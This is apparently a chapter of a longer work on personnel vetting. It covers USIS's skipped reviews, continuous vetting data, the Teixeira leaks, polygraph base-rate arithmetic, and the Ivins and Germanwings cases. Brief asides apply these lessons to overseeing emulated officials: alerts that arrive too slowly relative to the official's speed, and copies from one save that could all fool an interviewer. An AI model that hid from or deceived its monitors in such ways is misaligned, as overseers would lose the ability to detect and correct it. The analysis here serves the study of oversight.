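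### The reviews that USIS skipped

US Investigations Services (USIS) investigated Alexis in 2007. It was then the largest private supplier of background investigations to the government, and its contract with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) required it to review the quality of every investigation before submitting it.

In January 2014, the Justice Department filed a complaint accusing USIS of skipping that review on at least 665,000 investigations between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40 percent of those it submitted in that period. According to the complaint, staff used software to release batches of files that nobody had fully reviewed, which they called "dumping" or "flushing". They did it most when they needed to meet revenue targets, since the company was paid for delivering files. OPM also paid USIS almost $12 million in performance bonuses for 2008 to 2010.

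The case began with a lawsuit by Blake Percival, a former USIS manager. In 2015, USIS's parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it. It did not admit liability, and the allegations never went to trial. The alleged dumping started after USIS had finished its work on Alexis, so it cannot explain why his background report left out the gun.

An investigation without a final review may still be accurate, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many unfit people received clearances as a result. But adjudicators could not tell which files a reviewer had read, because USIS marked them all as complete. Unlike the missile officers at Malmstrom, who falsified evidence of their own fitness, USIS falsified evidence about its checks on other people, if the complaint was right. This could affect decisions about hundreds of thousands of people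 who had done nothing wrong.

### How the backlog stretched the intervals

OPM dropped USIS in 2014 and lost much of its capacity to investigate. In 2015, it discovered that hackers had stolen vetting files. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) attributes a further large loss of capacity to the theft. The report comes from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who run the government's vetting reforms. By 2018, OPM had about 725,000 unfinished cases, and a Top Secret clearance took 411 days.

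Officials coped partly by reinvestigating people less often. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, Jones's guide for job seekers, cites government instructions from March 2017 that extended the Top Secret interval to six years because of the backlog. The extension added half a year to the average wait before a reinvestigation came due, and the person then joined a long queue. This weakened the safeguard for the most sensitive posts without any evidence that the people in them had become more reliable.

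In 2018, the council began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. By early 2021, it had reduced the backlog to under 200,000 cases and the time for a Top Secret clearance to 141 days. The government also moved most investigations from OPM to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon. The larger change was to replace scheduled reinvestigations of everyone with automated checks to decide who needed attention.

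A 1995 presidential order still calls for periodic reinvestigation, but Jones explains that officials decided in 2020 to treat people in an approved continuous vetting program as meeting that requirement. DCSA stopped offering scheduled reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June shows that their number had already fallen sharply. Agencies scheduled 7,716 in the first three months of 2025, but only 73 in that quarter of 2026.

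### From enrollment to decision

Suppose an engineer at a shipyard receives a Secret clearance. RAND, a research organization, describes a six-step hiring process that ends with enrollment in continuous vetting. By then, the engineer has already completed a questionnaire and signed forms allowing the government to obtain records. DCSA's (2026) guidance for contractors requires the engineer to update the questionnaire every five years. This interval now applies to both clearance levels, so Secret holders must update the form twice as often as before.

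After enrollment, computers search for new records about the engineer. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records among the sources. The searches also cover credit reports and foreign travel. To detect arrests, the government is adding the FBI's Rap Back service, which keeps a person's fingerprints on file and notifies the employer if police anywhere in the country take matching prints. The minutes of a March 2026 meeting of the government's advisory committee on contractor security, NISPPAC (2026), describe a plan to enroll contractors in phases, starting with those whose fingerprints the FBI already has from 2018 or later.

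If police arrest the engineer for drunk driving, the system may raise an alert. DCSA staff then decide whether the alert is valid and serious enough to pursue. They check that the record belongs to the right person, which can be difficult with a common name, and whether the engineer or someone else has already reported the arrest. The engineer must still self-report under the reformed system, and doing so promptly gives officials less reason to suspect concealment.

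If the alert is worth pursuing, investigators gather the facts, for example by requesting court papers or interviewing the engineer. An adjudicator then decides how the arrest affects the clearance. The agency may help the engineer deal with a drinking problem, keep monitoring the case, or suspend or revoke the clearance. A full reinvestigation is still possible, but the Energy Department, for instance, conducts one only when it cannot otherwise resolve an alert or a self-report.

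The computer therefore only finds a record sooner than an investigator would have, and people still have to decide what it means. Automated checks save the cost of investigating employees whose records never change, but they can create a new queue if alerts arrive faster than people can assess them.

### Earlier warnings, and many more of them

The government had enrolled its whole national security workforce in continuous vetting by the end of 2022. DCSA continuously vetted about 4.18 million people in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The reform also covers federal employees without access to secrets, such as those in public trust positions, whose misconduct could seriously harm the public. Counting these employees, agencies had enrolled 78 percent of the vetted workforce by mid-2026, and they aim to enroll everyone by September 2028.

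Some early alerts were useful. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reported in 2021 that one alert had revealed a warrant for attempted murder five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation, and that another came eight years early. These examples show what the system can do, but the agency naturally chose striking ones.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025 cites a DCSA estimate that continuous vetting reveals problems an average of three years earlier in high-risk positions, such as those requiring Top Secret clearance, and seven years earlier in moderate-risk positions, such as those requiring Secret.

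These gains are larger than the old intervals would suggest. If problems arose evenly over a ten-year cycle, even instant detection would find them only five years sooner on average, plus the time an investigation takes. The seven-year figure could still be right if problems tend to arise soon after people receive a clearance, which is plausible because many Secret holders are young service members. But many of them would have left before their next reinvestigation, and the old system might never have found their problems, so the years saved are partly hypothetical.

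The same progress report gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. "Actionable" means that officials have new information to review, not that they have found someone unfit. At that rate, 4.18 million people would generate about 47,000 alerts a quarter. Over five years, there would be almost 23 alerts per 100 people, though some people would account for several.

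The number of alerts has changed sharply. The earlier figures below come from *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress. Jones estimated the later ones from a government chart that had no printed values.

| Period | Alerts needing review per quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | about 30,000 | Czyz |
| April to June 2025 | over 100,000 | Czyz |
| July to September 2025 | about 125,000 | Jones |
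| October to December 2025 | about 50,000 | Jones |
| January to March 2026 | about 53,000 | Jones |

Higher enrollment probably explains part of the rise in alerts, but enrollment did not fall when the alerts did. Jones found no official explanation for the drop. Employees probably did not suddenly behave much better, so officials may have changed what they counted or which records they searched.

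The number of alert cases waiting for further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. This helped to reverse an earlier fall in DCSA's total caseload. The agency had ended the queue for scheduled reinvestigations, but a queue of people with possible problems then began to grow. These cases are more likely than scheduled reinvestigations to involve a real problem, so delaying them is more dangerous.

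DCSA does not appear to publish the share of alerts that prove valid, which would show how much of this work is worthwhile. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have asked for better data and that the agency is collecting more information on how staff resolve alerts. The closest figures come from the Department of Homeland Security, which handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and rated 92 percent of them low-risk, 6 percent medium-risk and 2 percent high-risk. Since that is many times the recent government-wide total of actionable alerts, the department was probably counting raw matches that other agencies would filter out first. The ratings also measure how serious an alert looked, not whether it was true.

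The department took 13 days on average to review an alert, which is fast compared with a ten-year wait. For an emulated official running at 100 times human speed, however, 13 days would be more than three and a half years of subjective time. Computers could raise an alert about such an official almost immediately, but the official might experience the equivalent of most of a term in office before a human decided what the alert meant.

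The available figures deserve some caution, because GAO found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting data it checked from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete. In an earlier review, GAO found that the intelligence director's office had required agencies to enroll people but had not assessed how well the program performed. A third of the agencies in a GAO survey said that delays to the government's new vetting computer system had disrupted their continuous vetting. Developers were supposed to finish that system in 2019 but now aim for 2027.

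The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor" in mid-2026, mainly because improvements to continuous vetting were late. The rating measures progress against the reform's targets and deadlines. We don't know whether the program catches more unfit people than the old one did, because nobody has published a comparison of the people each system missed.

### Jack Teixeira and what records leave out

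Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared hundreds of pages of classified material with friends on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Pentagon had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting by late 2021, so he was presumably under automated review throughout the leaks, but it did not stop him.

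The people around him had noticed more. Supervisors saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. The next month, after he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing, they ordered him to stop digging into intelligence he did not need for his job. In January 2023, a colleague saw him reading such material again.

The Air Force inspector general reported that December that three people in the leaker's chain of supervision knew of up to four incidents and deliberately did not report them in full to security officials, because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leaks by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

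The supervisors' fear had some basis, given how readily commanders in the nuclear forces had once suspended people over minor medical problems. The unit had also encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. This made the behavior easier to excuse, because reading about the war in Ukraine could look like enthusiasm. But the supervisors also had stronger evidence in the notes and the repeated disobedience.

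Like the nuclear program's record checks, automated checks find only what has reached an institution that keeps records. Teixeira did not sell the documents, so he had no unexplained income. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends, which would not appear in a credit report. The checks would also miss someone who has gradually lost faith in the government, unless that person's travel or spending changes or they break the law.

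The old investigations could not reveal what a person was thinking either, but investigators for a Top Secret clearance talked to colleagues and neighbors, who might mention resentment or a sudden change in behavior. Under the new system, they may not have those conversations unless a record or report first gives them a reason. Ending routine interviews has saved the government a great deal of effort, and many of the interviews were probably uninformative. But investigators have also lost a chance to directly question colleagues who would never have volunteered a report.

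Officials have considered filling this gap with annual appraisals to identify people who need support before they become a security risk, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2024). A supervisor could record a bereavement or a growing grievance that appears in no database. But supervisors might fill in the form the same way every year, particularly if an honest answer could lead to them losing a member of staff.

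Records of what people do at work could also help. After news of the leaks broke, investigators found that Teixeira had used his government computer to search classified reports for the word "leak". Operators could keep a much fuller record of an emulated official's work, covering every document opened and every message sent. This might reveal that an official had begun reading material unrelated to the job, as Teixeira did. Someone would still have to judge whether the official was curious or preparing a betrayal, which Teixeira's supervisors found hard even though they could observe him in person.

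### Privacy and fairness

Under continuous vetting, the government keeps searching the records of millions of people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. In a typical quarter, about 99 in 100 produce no new actionable alert. Under the old system, they could at least expect the government not to check their bank records for years at a time.

Defenders can reply that employees agree to the searches, and that the old investigators looked at much the same records. An automated check may also feel less intrusive than an agent asking the neighbors about someone's drinking. These are good points, but the consent is limited in practice. An engineer who has spent 20 years on classified projects cannot easily refuse a new kind of check and find similar work elsewhere. The stronger justification is that people who hold secrets can do unusual harm, but this reason is weaker for the low-risk employees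 whom the government plans to enroll next.

Collecting so much personal information also creates a security risk. The theft from OPM in 2015 exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people. Such files can list debts, affairs and foreign relatives, which would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to blackmail or recruit. DCSA has since adopted GAO's cybersecurity recommendations for the new computer system, but it does not expect to retire the old equipment until fiscal year 2028.

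An alert can also harm an employee before anyone has judged the case. LaToya Coleman, who manages security at the contractor MANTECH, told the advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programs. DCSA said it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. An employee with a harmless alert is in a similar position to the nuclear technicians who were suspended after visiting the dentist, except that the employee may not know who is handling the case or how long it will take.

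Some records are unfair even when they are accurate. Police arrest some innocent people and patrol some neighborhoods more than others, so a system that searches for arrests will flag some groups more often than their conduct warrants. Medical debt can make a responsible person look reckless. Adjudicators are supposed to consider the whole person, which gives them room to correct for these problems. The Performance Accountability Council has also commissioned studies of bias in vetting. The new questionnaire asks only about the most serious mental illnesses, partly so that employees will be less afraid to seek treatment.

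Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Pentagon's office for clearance hearings, told the committee in March 2026 that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. His office also reviews the formal statements of reasons that the government must give contractors before denying or revoking a clearance. In the previous year, its lawyers reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

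Those 90 rejections show that the safeguard works and why it is needed. Investigators and adjudicators had already handled these cases, yet almost 9 percent of the statements contained an error serious enough for a lawyer to send them back. For 65 years, contractors have had the right to contest such decisions on the record. Service members and the Pentagon's civilian employees do not yet have the same protection, although Russell-Hunter said the department was working to extend it to them.

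## Polygraph screening and the arithmetic of rare faults

Record checks can reveal arrests and debts but may miss a careful spy, so agencies that guard the most sensitive secrets also question their staff with a polygraph. The instrument records heart rate and other bodily processes, and an examiner infers from changes in them whether the person is lying. Screening doesn't investigate a particular crime, so the examiner asks general questions, such as whether the employee has ever given secrets to an unauthorized person.

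The polygraph can miss spies, as it did twice with Aldrich Ames. But when spies are rare, it is likely to flag far more innocent people than it misses spies.

### From accuracy to the share of correct flags

Suppose an agency tests 100,000 people, 100 of whom are spies. The test flags 99 percent of spies and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 spies, but also 999 of the 99,900 innocent people. Of the 1,098 people flagged, only 9 percent are spies.

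The calculation needs three numbers: the base rate, the detection rate (the share of unfit people whom the test flags) and the false positive rate (the share of fit people whom it flags). Multiplying the base rate by the detection rate gives the unfit people flagged, as a share of everyone tested. Multiplying the rest of the population by the false positive rate gives the fit people flagged. The share of flags that are correct is the first result divided by the sum of the two:

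**correct share = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)**

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. In the example, the share of flags that are correct is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or about 0.09. For half the flags to be correct at this base rate, the test could flag only about one innocent person in a thousand.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known example of this problem comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which examined whether polygraphs were suitable for screening Energy Department laboratory staff. The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An index of 0.90 means that the test would rate a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of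 ten. The council thought polygraphs would be less accurate than this in real screening.

Examiners still have to choose a threshold, which is how suspicious a result must look before it counts as a failure. The council gave the results for two thresholds, and the last column here follows from its figures:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Others who fail | Spies who pass | Others who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
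|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 | 4.9% |

With the strict threshold, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight spies. With the lenient one, they would have only 41 cases, but eight spies would stay at work. The lenient test would classify more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

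The National Research Council's table gives 1,598 innocent failures for the strict threshold, but a note to a later chapter gives 1,664. The Council's statistical model gives roughly 1,660, so the table probably uses a false positive rate rounded to 16 percent. The difference does not affect the argument.

Criminal suspects who failed the same test would be much more likely to be guilty. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, 83 percent of those who failed at the strict threshold would be guilty, and 98 percent at the lenient one. A police force's good experience with the polygraph is therefore a poor reason to screen laboratory employees with it.

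The base rate also matters more than the quality of the test. At the strict threshold, the National Research Council calculated 452 false positives for each spy caught with an accuracy index of 0.80, and 208 with an index of 0.90, so a considerably better test would cut the number by about half. But if one person in 100 were a spy instead of one in 1,000, even the weaker test would produce only 45 false positives for each spy caught. Examiners would therefore gain more by testing only people they already had some evidence against than by improving the test.

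Nobody knows the true base rate, which varies by type of fault. The council expected careless disclosure, including to a spouse, to be much more common than espionage.

Agencies seemed to prefer lenient thresholds. The National Research Council cites 8,784 Defense Department examinations, of which only 290, about 3 percent, produced a significant response or substantive information. If nearly all of those 290 were false positives, such a program would catch 48 percent of major violators with an accuracy index of 0.90, and 25 percent with an index of 0.80. The FBI tested about 700 staff after discovering that its agent Robert Hanssen had spied for Moscow, and fewer than 1 percent had unresolved results. The council judged that Hanssen would probably have passed such a test three times in 15 years of spying.

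A strict threshold can also take people away from important work without showing that they did anything wrong, as the Air Force's suspensions over dental visits did. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which in practice suspended the officers concerned, sometimes for years.

### The evidence on accuracy

The council based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies, but considered them weak. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that the main US science agencies normally require for funding. All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and only four simulated screening by following the incident with general questions. A volunteer who has pretended to steal something knows exactly what the lie is and has little to lose, whereas in screening, an employee who once mentioned a project to a friend may not know whether "no" is a truthful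 answer and may lose a career over it.

In field studies, researchers often could not establish independently who had lied, and some studies included examiners who already knew the evidence in the case. The National Research Council concluded that the published accuracy figures were probably too high. The median accuracy index in the laboratory data was 0.86, below the 0.90 the council assumed in its example.

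Polygraph practitioners argued that laboratory studies instead underestimate the test's accuracy, because real suspects have more reason to be afraid. The council found neither a convincing theory nor good evidence for this. Fear is also an unreliable sign of lying, because truthful people may be afraid of failing too. The council still accepted that polygraphs distinguish lies from truth much better than chance when the questions are about a specific incident and the person tested has not been trained to beat the test.

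A spy may well have been trained to beat the polygraph. People can consciously alter all the bodily responses it measures, and some laboratory studies suggest that they can learn to do this well enough to pass. The council could not tell whether examiners would reliably notice. Its table assumes that nobody tries, so the number of missed spies could be higher. Innocent employees have less reason to prepare, so such training could weaken the test most among the people it is meant to find.

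### Deterrence and admissions

Agencies have reasons to use the polygraph even though it detects few spies. The prospect of a polygraph may deter some people from applying for sensitive jobs or from leaking. Others confess during the examination. Security officials told the National Research Council that polygraphs were much more useful than background checks for uncovering disqualifying conduct.

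A true admission is valuable however an examiner gets it, but it does not show that the polygraph can detect lies. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when connected to a real polygraph than to a dummy machine they believe is real. It thought polygraph testing probably has a deterrent effect, but found little research on what produces it. Admissions and deterrence both depend on people believing that the test works, and evidence that it does not would eventually weaken that belief.

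Officials may also come to believe in the polygraph. The council found that many people in counterintelligence considered anyone who passed to be "cleared". In its example, one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and among those who pass at the lenient threshold, about one in 1,245 still is. If supervisors watch those people less closely because they passed, the screening could make the agency less safe. The most determined spies are also the least likely to confess, so admissions may mostly reveal lesser faults.

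The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It said that if agencies used them anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*, the Energy Department later stopped screening applicants and staff without a specific cause but refused to abolish the test. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes a cut in the number of employees covered, from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. Other agencies kept their programs, and a directive described by the Federation of American Scientists (2014) allowed them to expand those programs or start new ones.

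### Psychological tests for insider risk

The same arithmetic applies to psychological tests for insider risk, the risk that someone will use trusted access to do harm. The National Research Council noted that its conclusions hold for any procedure of similar accuracy. If a questionnaire flagged 80 percent of future spies and 16 percent of everyone else, the employer of those 10,000 people would again have to investigate about 1,600 of them. In 2003, the council knew of no alternative that had outperformed the polygraph.

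It is also hard to measure how well a questionnaire predicts betrayal. Researchers would have to test thousands of people and then wait years to see who became a spy. Suppose they followed 10,000 employees, ten became spies, and the questionnaire had flagged eight of them. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. Researchers would also count any uncaught spies as loyal employees.

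Researchers could instead check the questionnaire against more common misconduct, such as theft or drug use, but they would then have to show that the people who do these things are also the ones who betray secrets. Polygraph screening of job applicants relies on a similar inference, and the National Research Council found no explicit theory to justify it. Violence has also been difficult to predict. The council remarked that courts kept relying on predictions of violence although psychologists and psychiatrists readily admitted that science could not provide them, even if methods were improving.

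These tests make more sense for common problems. If 5 percent of employees had serious depression, a questionnaire with the same error rates would flag 1,920 of the 10,000, and 400 of those, about one in five, would be depressed. A psychologist could reasonably talk to all 1,920, as long as a flag led to a conversation and not a suspension. The Energy Department's reliability program similarly uses interviews with a psychologist more often than standard tests.

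### When a second test helps

Doctors often test for rare diseases in stages. A mammogram flags many healthy women along with those who have cancer, and a biopsy then shows which of the flagged women have it. Security officials could similarly give a second test to the 1,606 employees who failed the first.

Suppose the second test has the same error rates but its mistakes are independent of the first test's, so an innocent person who failed the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the second. It will flag about 6.4 of the eight remaining spies and 256 of the 1,598 innocent people. The share of flagged people who are spies rises from 0.5 to 2.4 percent.

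Each failed test, if independent of the others, multiplies the odds that a person is a spy by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.80 / 0.16, or five. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 200 after one failure, 1 to 40 after two and 1 to 8 after three. The person is more likely than not to be a spy only after five failures. By then, about seven of the ten spies would have passed at least one test and been cleared.

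Officials could avoid losing those spies by investigating anyone who failed either of two tests. They would catch an average of 9.6 of the ten spies but also flag about 2,940 innocent people. A second test can reduce false positives or false negatives, depending on how officials combine the results, but this kind of rule does not reduce both.

These gains shrink quickly when the tests share their errors. An innocent employee who fails because questions about loyalty make her anxious will probably be anxious the next time too. Suppose that a certain share of second results simply repeat the first, while the others are independent:

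| Second results that repeat the first | Spies failing both | Others failing both | Share of double failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 256 | 2.4% |
| 25% | 6.8 | 591 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 7.2 | 927 | 0.8% |
| All | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |

If the second test repeats the first result in only a quarter of cases, two-thirds of the improvement from retesting disappears. If it always repeats the first result, it adds no information, although an adjudicator may see two failures as strong evidence.

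Examiners can themselves introduce shared errors. The National Research Council pointed out that when several examiners judge a chart separately, averaging their judgments tends to cancel individual mistakes. If each sees the previous verdict first, they will agree more often but probably be less accurate. Detailed scoring instructions can also increase agreement while reducing accuracy when nobody knows the best way to score, because everyone then makes the same mistake.

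A better second check uses a different kind of evidence. An honest employee who fails one polygraph because she is anxious may fail a second for the same reason, but her anxiety will not affect her bank records. Ames's bank deposits, for example, did not depend on how he reacted to questions. The council found no serious studies of how best to combine polygraphs with other checks, so nobody could say how independent such evidence was in practice.

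Testers could easily mistake interviews with 100 copies of an emulated official, all restarted from the same save, for independent evidence. The copies would have the same temperament, secrets and skill at lying, so if the original could fool the interviewer, most of them probably could too. The testers would learn more from the staged situations and software inspections that Shulman suggested than from another hundred interviews.

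### Leak hunts in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, the US government has used polygraphs more widely to look for leaks. *DHS Secretary Kristi Noem’s Anti-Leak Polygraph Directive Disclosed*, from a group that campaigns against polygraphs, reproduces a Department of Homeland Security memo of February 12, 2025. The memo ordered the first department-wide polygraph program for vetting staff and required every examination to include a question about unauthorized communications with outside organizations, including the media and nonprofits.

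The Pentagon's policy was less steady. Salon (2025), citing The Washington Post, reported that the department started giving polygraphs to senior officers and staff because of leaks, then stopped after an adviser complained to the White House. That October, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025) described a new plan for random polygraphs among about 5,000 people in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff.

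In the summer of 2026, leaks about US weapons stockpiles led to another round of polygraph tests. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that examiners had questioned officers and civilians in August. *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) reported that several dozen people had been tested, including some combatant commanders. Two of CBS's sources said that nobody had failed the questions about leaking to the media.

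That result does little to clear them. Suppose 50 people took the test and one was the leaker. At the council's strict threshold, about eight of the 49 innocent people would fail, and the chance of all 49 passing would be about 1 in 5,000. If nobody failed, the examiners were probably using a much more lenient standard. At the council's lenient threshold, the leaker would pass four times out of five. A test about a known leak may be more accurate than general screening because examiners can ask about specific events, but its error rates are unknown.

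The Pentagon has also been trying to modernize the test. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that declassified slides and earlier official statements described AI tools that would estimate trustworthiness from people's words, voices and faces. After Defense News asked about critics' concerns, DCSA replied that its current research did not include generative AI, large language models, or the analysis of voices or facial expressions. It did not address other models in the slides, which would search speech and writing for signs of deception, and it did not rule out using the excluded methods later. Adding such a tool to a polygraph would help only if it made different mistakes, but the questions that make a nervous employee's heart race may well make her voice shake too.

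## Hidden illness: an anthrax scientist and airline pilots

Doctors who review fitness for duty mostly have to take people at their word, unlike polygraph examiners, who start from the possibility that someone is lying. A short examination reveals little about a person's mental health. The US Army's main biodefense laboratory relied on self-reports from an anthrax researcher whom the FBI later accused of murder, and European aviation doctors relied on self-reports from a pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner.

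### Bruce Ivins's psychiatric history

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had prepared and sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

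A year later, a federal judge authorized the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of nine, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins' sealed medical records. According to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011), its task was to examine his mental health and draw lessons for preventing bioterrorism. Associated Press' *Panel* reports the group's finding that Ivins already had a long history of mental illness when the laboratory hired him in 1980. The panel said this history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance, and therefore from working with anthrax, if officials had known about it.

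He nevertheless passed a background check when he was hired and continued to satisfy the laboratory's annual medical questionnaire. The military gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks. It did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

Ivins left his psychiatric history off the annual medical forms he gave the laboratory. But on other disclosure forms, he named a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he joined the laboratory, and he signed several waivers of his medical privacy. Background investigators had her name, which could have led them to the problem, but they never interviewed her or read her records. The laboratory and the investigators may each have assumed that the other would notice anything serious.

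The panel recommended that the military require privacy waivers from everyone seeking or keeping a clearance and train investigators to follow up on signs of mental illness. Waivers alone would not have helped with Ivins, who had already signed some.

His colleagues also knew things that reviewers did not. He had told a coworker about paranoid and delusional thoughts. Many colleagues saw him deteriorate in his last months at work, when he once had a black eye from a drunken fall, but they kept quiet, as the Marines at Bangor had.

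The Army finally restricted his work for other reasons. In November 2007, after the FBI searched his house, the Army barred him from working with the strain of anthrax used in the attacks. The Associated Press reported that the Army suspended his access to all laboratories in March 2008 because he had not promptly reported an accident. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on “Biological Surety”* (2008) cites a Washington Post report that he kept his clearance and laboratory access until July 10. On either account, he kept some access for months after the FBI's search.

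### What the case shows if Ivins was innocent

The scientific evidence against Ivins was weaker than the FBI had claimed. A National Research Council committee spent 18 months reviewing it, including the analysis of a flask of spores from his laboratory. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The committee did not contradict the FBI's conclusion that Ivins was the mailer, and the National Academies explain that it had no mandate to assess handwriting, fingerprints or behavioral evidence. The FBI replied that its case also rested on traditional detective work, but it had earlier spent years pursuing another former Fort Detrick researcher, Steven Hatfill, without result.

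The psychiatric panel found the FBI's case persuasive and called Ivins "psychologically disposed" to send the letters, as Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reported. But the panel worked from the FBI's files, and its chairman had advised the FBI on the investigation. A commentary in The Hospitalist warned that such dual roles can introduce bias and noted that most of the panel's behavioral experts were not board-certified forensic psychiatrists.

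The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) says that no panel member believed a bioterrorist profile exists. Someone with Ivins's medical history might therefore be harmless. The panel also interpreted his records knowing what the FBI had accused him of.

If Ivins was innocent, better screening of him would not have prevented the attacks, and we can't use his case to judge whether mental illness predicts violence. The FBI's pursuit might also have caused some of his decline. Even so, officials had a psychiatrist's name and permission to contact her, but failed to discover a history their own rules treated as disqualifying. His colleagues' silence would still matter too, because a scientist who is drinking heavily can cause a laboratory accident.

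### Reliability rules for laboratories

The Army began planning a reliability program for its biological laboratories long before it learned of Ivins's psychiatric history. *The Army Biological Personnel Reliability Program (BPRP)* (U.S. Army, 2009) traces the program to a 2001 inspector general's review and says that the Army modeled it on its existing rules for chemical weapons. *DoDI 5210.89* (Department of Defense, 2006) set criteria for staff across the department. As in the nuclear program, certifying officials screen people and keep evaluating them, and reviewing officials oversee the process.

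The Army issued revised rules the week Ivins died. They barred anyone who was aggressive or threatening toward others from working with dangerous biological agents. They also listed "arrogance, inflexibility, suspiciousness, hostility" among the traits that might disqualify someone. A supervisor could use this list to remove a merely stubborn colleague as well as a frightening one.

Other American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, known as Tier 1 agents, face similar rules. According to *Trimming tiers*, their staff must undergo continuing suitability assessments and report relevant changes in themselves and their colleagues. Screening delays research. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* estimates that medical and behavioral screening for the highest-security laboratories takes one to two months or longer.

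A duty to report might not have revealed Ivins's illness, since he already filled in a medical form every year and left out the most important facts. An investigator who called the psychiatrist he had named would have been more likely to discover it.

### The Germanwings co-pilot

On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings Airbus left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. When the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and kept the door locked. Ten minutes later, the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing everyone. The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, concluded that the co-pilot had planned his suicide. On the outbound flight that morning, he had selected the same altitude several times while alone in the cockpit.

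Airline pilots must hold a medical certificate, and the co-pilot first obtained his in April 2008. That August, he developed severe depression with suicidal thoughts, which lasted until July 2009. Lufthansa's medical center initially refused to renew his certificate, but issued a new one after his psychiatrist declared him fully recovered. The new certificate would become invalid if he relapsed.

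The center's doctors kept renewing his certificate until July 2014. They all knew about his depression but assessed his mental health only by talking to him and observing his behavior. No psychiatrist or psychologist took part in these renewals. Canceling the certificate after a relapse was a sensible precaution, but it also meant he could lose his career by reporting one.

His symptoms returned in December 2014. He saw several private doctors, some of whom prescribed antidepressants and sleeping pills. On March 10, 2015, one referred him to a psychiatric hospital for possible psychosis (a loss of contact with reality). Two days later, the same doctor signed him off work for 19 days. He did not give Germanwings the medical certificate, and the crash happened on the 13th of those days.

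None of the doctors alerted the aviation authorities. German doctors could go to prison for up to a year for breaking medical confidentiality. The law made an exception for imminent danger but did not define the term, and the doctors probably assumed their patient would stay at home. His colleagues reported no concerns either, although he had flown on 35 days in the previous three months. Airline pilots may fly with the same colleague only a few times, so they have less chance to notice changes than people who share an office.

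The BEA suggested three reasons for the co-pilot's silence. His illness may have impaired his judgment, he probably feared losing the career he loved, and he stood to lose his income. His insurance would have made a single payment of about €60,000, roughly the cost of his training, but would not have replaced his salary. These reasons are partly guesswork, because his relatives and private doctors declined to be interviewed.

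### Why aviation doctors depend on disclosure

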